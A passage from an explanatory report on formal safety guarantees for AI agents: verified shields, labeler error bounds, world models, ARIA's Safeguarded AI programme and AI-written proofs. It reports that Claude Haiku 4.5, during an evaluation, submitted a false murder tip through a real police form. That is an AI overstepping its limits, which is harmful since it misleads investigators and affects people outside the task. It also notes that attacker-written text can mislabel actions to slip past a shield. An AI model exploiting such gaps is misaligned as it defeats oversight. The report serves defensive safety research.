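Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation to see what happens when a fact is missing. A state such as "in the protected directory and able to write" then covers both situations where writing is the authorized task and situations where it is the harm. A filter that receives only the remaining facts must treat them alike, so it either blocks the task or permits the harm. A statistical test on the logs detected the problem in four of the seven cases with enough data, but Baheri and Wei warn that such tests "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". None of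 the four facts describes what the agent writes in the file.

### From free text to a finite label

All these systems need a step that turns text into input for a finite table. In MENTOR, a language model called the labeler reads each free-text result and chooses one label from a short list, or none. If a distance tool returns a sentence containing "700 km", the labeler should choose "at least 500 km", and the graph then permits a flight. *ShieldAgent* (2025) similarly assigns values to its predicates, sometimes by giving a query a yes-or-no label, before it formally verifies the rules.

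The formal part does not check whether the label is correct. If the labeler reads "430 km" and chooses "at least 500 km", the shield will permit a flight that the manual forbids, and its record will show full compliance. The opposite error only blocks a flight that the manual permits. Because the label stays in the record, either error can affect every later decision about that trip.

An error rate can be carried through to the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that no violation occurs if all labels are right, a run needs n labels, and each is wrong with probability e. Then

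P(violation) ≤ P(at least one wrong label) ≤ n × e

With 20 labels and an error rate of 1%, the guarantee changes from "never" to "in at most 20% of runs". The true figure may be much lower, because many errors are harmless. But it could be higher if an attacker controls the text, because an error rate measured on ordinary text is a poor guide to the error rate on text written to cause errors.

Sometimes none of the labels fits a reply. Suppose the reviewer in the five-state workflow replies by email instead of clicking a button, and writes "Looks good once legal has seen it." The table has only "approves" and "rejects". If a program chooses "approves", the message goes out before the lawyers have read it, even though the proof that every message follows an approval is still correct. The company could treat every unclear reply as a rejection, which would delay some messages but prevent an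 unclear reply from causing one to be sent.

Better still, designers can avoid interpreting text. A button marked "Approve" is less flexible than an email but leaves much less to interpret. Agent-C handles refunds this way, so nobody has to judge whether the customer's explanation sounds convincing. The policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. For the original method, Agent-C compares the proposed account with the one in the database.

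Where text is unavoidable, the labeler's quality matters. Anand and colleagues found that open-weights models struggled to label text, while GPT-4.1 mini did so satisfactorily. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, reached a similar level after training on labels from GPT-4.1. The researchers still list the labeler as a limitation because it makes the shield's behavior less predictable.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

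Actions need labels too, and a broad label can hide the difference between a trivial act and a serious one. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

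The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behavior and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

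Nothing indicates that a verified workflow surrounded the model, so the incident isn't evidence that one failed. It does illustrate that a single entry in such a workflow can cover very different actions. An agent with the states OPEN PAGE, FILL IN FORM, SUBMIT and DONE passes through the same states whether it searches a library catalog, signs up for a newsletter or sends the police a tip about a murder. A list of these transitions can establish that the agent never submits a form before filling it in, but whether submitting it causes harm depends on whose form it is and whether the contents are true.

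Test designers can make the same mistake. Anand and colleagues found that the official checker for SOP-Bench, another set of agent tasks, accepted some incorrect runs because it didn't read the relevant details of the tool calls. A checker that ignores cabin class, for example, can't distinguish a business-class booking from an economy one.

The remedy is to split the action. Baheri and Wei require that anything about an action that affects safety, such as the path of the file to delete, appear in either the action's label or the state. For forms, the label could include the page's purpose, but a model would have to read and classify the page, with the errors described above. A list of permitted web addresses is cruder but more reliable, because a program can compare addresses without understanding the pages. An agent that was only practicing could then submit forms on test pages built for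 it, but would need a person's approval to submit them anywhere else.

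## The dispute over mathematical safety guarantees for AI

The filters around language-model agents guarantee fairly modest properties, such as the order of an agent's tool calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed guarantees for AI systems powerful enough to endanger large numbers of people. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote *Introduction to Embedded Systems*. Dalrymple was then running Safeguarded AI, a programme on the same idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

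Proponents of mathematical safety guarantees argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Proponents cite bridge engineering as a better model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

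### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. Each part is meant to supply one premise of the argument from an enumerated controller to a safe one:

| Part | What it provides | Premise | At the level crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | 2 | One train that never reverses, and working sensors |
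| Safety specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | 4 | The controller is never in UP while a train is On |
| Verifier | A proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation | 1 | The exhaustive search |

No component of the design is dedicated to premise 3, that the checked description matches the running system. But the design makes this premise easier to satisfy, because every output must pass the verifier before it reaches the world. The verifier can check a plan or a piece of code instead of the neural network that produced it, so the network can remain a black box. The checking software and the hardware it runs on still have to work as described.

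Without a world model, one can only prove things about a system's inputs and outputs, for example that "immediately after every *approach*, the controller is in DOWN." Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, and this property meets the highest because it holds in every possible world. However, it describes only the controller, not the trains. The second level is models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law, followed by causal models audited by experts, causal models learned by a machine, black-box simulators, and no model at all. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

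The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows what this can cost. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.001, this gives:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
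| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless. But guaranteeing 99% over 10,000 steps, which is less than three hours at one step per second, requires an ε of about one in a million. The proof doesn't supply that number. Under the 3/T rule used for railway software, supporting it would take about three million steps without an observed error, and only if future steps resemble past ones. So the proposal still needs testing, though the testing can focus on the world model, which many AI systems could share.

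### Physics, biology and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that no world model will soon be good enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers had formally verified software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor in the computer or the success of the landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

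Biological systems are even harder to simulate. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time in one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need starting data. Mapping about one-millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

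Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be conservative rather than complete, meaning it allows for everything the real world might do and some things it won't. To model people, they suggest using a set of possible behaviors, with a proof that covers all of them.

This works well for some problems. Suppose a self-driving car follows another at 20 meters per second, reacts within half a second and can brake at 6 meters per second squared. If the car ahead never brakes harder than 8, a gap of 19 meters always prevents a collision:

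(20 × 0.5 + 20²/12) − 20²/16 ≈ 18.3 meters

The proof holds regardless of why the driver ahead brakes, but it depends on the deceleration limit of 8, which fails if the car ahead hits a wall. Cautious assumptions can also restrict how the car drives. If the model allows any pedestrian on the pavement to step into the road at any moment, the car can hardly ever drive past one at a useful speed.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals about DNA, and each side of the dispute is right about a different one. The first is a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This needs only the kind of list discussed earlier and doesn't require simulating bodies. The second is an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Nobody has such a model, and a conservative substitute would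 have to reject nearly every unfamiliar sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The attacker's model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. Their better reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. That is an advantage, but the beliefs could still be false.

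### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overclaim. The talk describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. Each gap between neighboring levels is hard to close. On this view, a world model and a verifier don't solve the safety problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound.

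Moving a problem can be progress if it makes the problem easier to inspect. The analysis of ACAS X replaced a question about hundreds of billions of table entries with formulas and a few assumptions that an experienced pilot can dispute, such as how quickly a pilot responds. A specification of "harm" for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that whether advice is harmful may depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort directly into threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

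Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers doesn't help, because computers round them and the rounding can cause bugs.

Designing systems so that they can be verified largely answers this objection. The verifier can check outputs, as described above, or engineers can replace the network with a program that carries a proof. This approach also answers most worries about undecidability, as it did for the argument that superintelligence can't be contained.

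But not everything a network does can become a readable program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes safety by design, gives the example of a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognize their mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at such tasks. Some AI would therefore remain unverified, and managing its risks would require other methods.

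### Searching a world model

Others doubt that anyone could search a world model at all. A search that runs out of time misses some states, and if a search merges states, its result depends on how well they were merged.

Merging states doesn't have to cause errors, as the three-state garage counter showed. If the merging is too coarse, the proof fails, which makes the system less useful but not more dangerous, provided its owner leaves the AI switched off.

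A proof can also do without a search. Suppose a robot moves along an endless path that starts at a cliff edge. At each step it moves one meter away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one meter toward it with probability 1/3. Give each distance d the score (1/2)^d, which equals 1 at the edge. The average score after the next move is

2/3 × (1/2)^(d+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(d−1) = (1/2)^d

so the score never rises on average. The probability of ever reaching the edge therefore can't exceed the starting score. From 20 meters away, that is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The path has infinitely many positions, and one line of algebra covers them all.

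Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham working on certificates of this type. For complicated systems, an AI could search for the score and a small trusted program could check it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes such certificates as a promising alternative where the state space is too large for older techniques.

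Certificates answer the objection about search, but they depend just as heavily on the world model. If a wet floor makes the robot equally likely to move either way, it will eventually reach the edge with probability 1. The certificate's algebra is still correct, but it uses a movement probability of 2/3, which is wrong for the wet floor.

### Safe modes and proofs between rivals

Because the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system as it runs and switch it off if observations contradict the model. Switching off can itself be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so they add a trustworthy backup controller that brings the system to a safe state. The backup needs its own world model, with weaker assumptions.

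This monitor, like the one at the level crossing, has to act while a safe action is still available. A car can often pull over, though the Cruise accident showed that this is not always safe. Once an AI has published the recipe for a pathogen, it has no comparable action left to take.

Another proposal is to approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify. With ε = 0.001 per step, a 100-step period has a 90% safety guarantee, but the guarantee over ten consecutive periods is 37%, the same as for a single period of 1,000 steps. Renewal improves on this only if someone uses it to correct the world model.

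Dalrymple and colleagues also claim a political benefit. Anyone can run a proof checker, so companies or countries that distrust each other could confirm the same guarantee. The researchers compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which succeeded largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

Dickson objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. It might contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections. The comparison with arms treaties tends to support this, since inspectors have to visit sites as well as read declarations.

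Rivals can use a checkable proof to settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they still have to agree on the specification and the world model, and to find out what is actually running. Ammann treats that last task as an open problem and suggests confidential computing and supply-chain security as starting points.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original thesis, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through only after verification.

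The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled a competition to develop specialized machine learning for the project. General-purpose models had improved so fast that they would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical and software tools.

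In 2026 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because ARIA considers one of its hypotheses falsified. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. Ammann adds in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

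ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, and it doesn't say that Dickson was right about world models. Still, ARIA has put its money into the field where the world model is smallest. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that this attack surface is bounded and can in principle be fully described, and that if a proof confines a program to its specified behavior, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

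The reasoning in ARIA's call is very close to inferring safety from a complete list of states, but the call excludes attacks that rely on tricked employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels such as power use. ARIA cites an estimate that purely cyber attacks, the kind the call covers, account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so complete success would leave more than half of that cost. The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the model of the attacker may omit real routes of attack, and that assumptions about the underlying system may fail in use.

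For this reason, an independent red team attacks the results. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set September 2026 as the first start date and November 2027 as the end date, so most of the evidence is still to come.

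The best existing evidence that attackers can't easily break such systems comes from HACMS, a program that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It built formally verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a manned helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) recounts that expert red teams couldn't break the software.

### After AI learned to write proofs

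The labor required for verification used to be a strong argument against the whole proposal. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In 2025, according to ARIA, researchers gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

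Those figures are already old. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that lean-zip, the compression program whose proofs held up while the code around them failed, took about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months. Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic has also announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

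Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid ones, so nobody has to trust the model. But the checker can't detect when a specification describes the wrong behavior.

*SWE-Proof* measured how much a correct specification matters, using real software issues. Given one, an AI agent resolved between 94.0% and 96.2% of the issues, depending on the proof language, up from 85.0%, which eliminated at least 60% of the failures. When the agent had to write the specification itself, also requiring a verified implementation changed its score by at most 1.6 percentage points. The agent had been missing information about what the person wanted, which a correct specification supplies. Writing the program and the proof was evidently not what held it back.

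Mistakes of this kind can pass proofs and some tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and formally verified. One component belonged to FrodoKEM, an encryption method with several key sizes. The agent's version always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, and the code matched the standard's published test values for that size. Only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

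Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could also help with specifications, by criticizing proposed ones or producing cases where two candidate specifications differ so that a person can choose between them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that it is now feasible to generate code and specifications together and verify one against the other. This catches mismatches between the two but, as with MENTOR's rules and tests, misses any misreading they share. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that this kind of error is hard to measure, because a specification can be free of syntax and type errors and still express the wrong relation.

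Dickson expected roughly this division of labor, with AI helping to prove theorems but not to model the world or specify what people want from it. Dickson also predicted that AI would provide major help against the most significant threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That prediction now looks too pessimistic for cybersecurity, where general-purpose models already write useful proofs, though nobody has yet shown that they can secure production software at scale.

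The prediction has held up better for the physical and social world. FrodoKEM has a written standard and published test values that can reveal a bad specification, but nobody has a comparable reference for how a hospital or an economy will respond to an AI's decisions. *The Singapore Consensus* describes rigorous world models as still challenging to construct, and much of the work is still done slowly by people. One team in the programme, SAILS, is building mathematical models of how medicines move from factories to patients, and it interviewed more than 80 people who work in that supply chain to learn how it operates.
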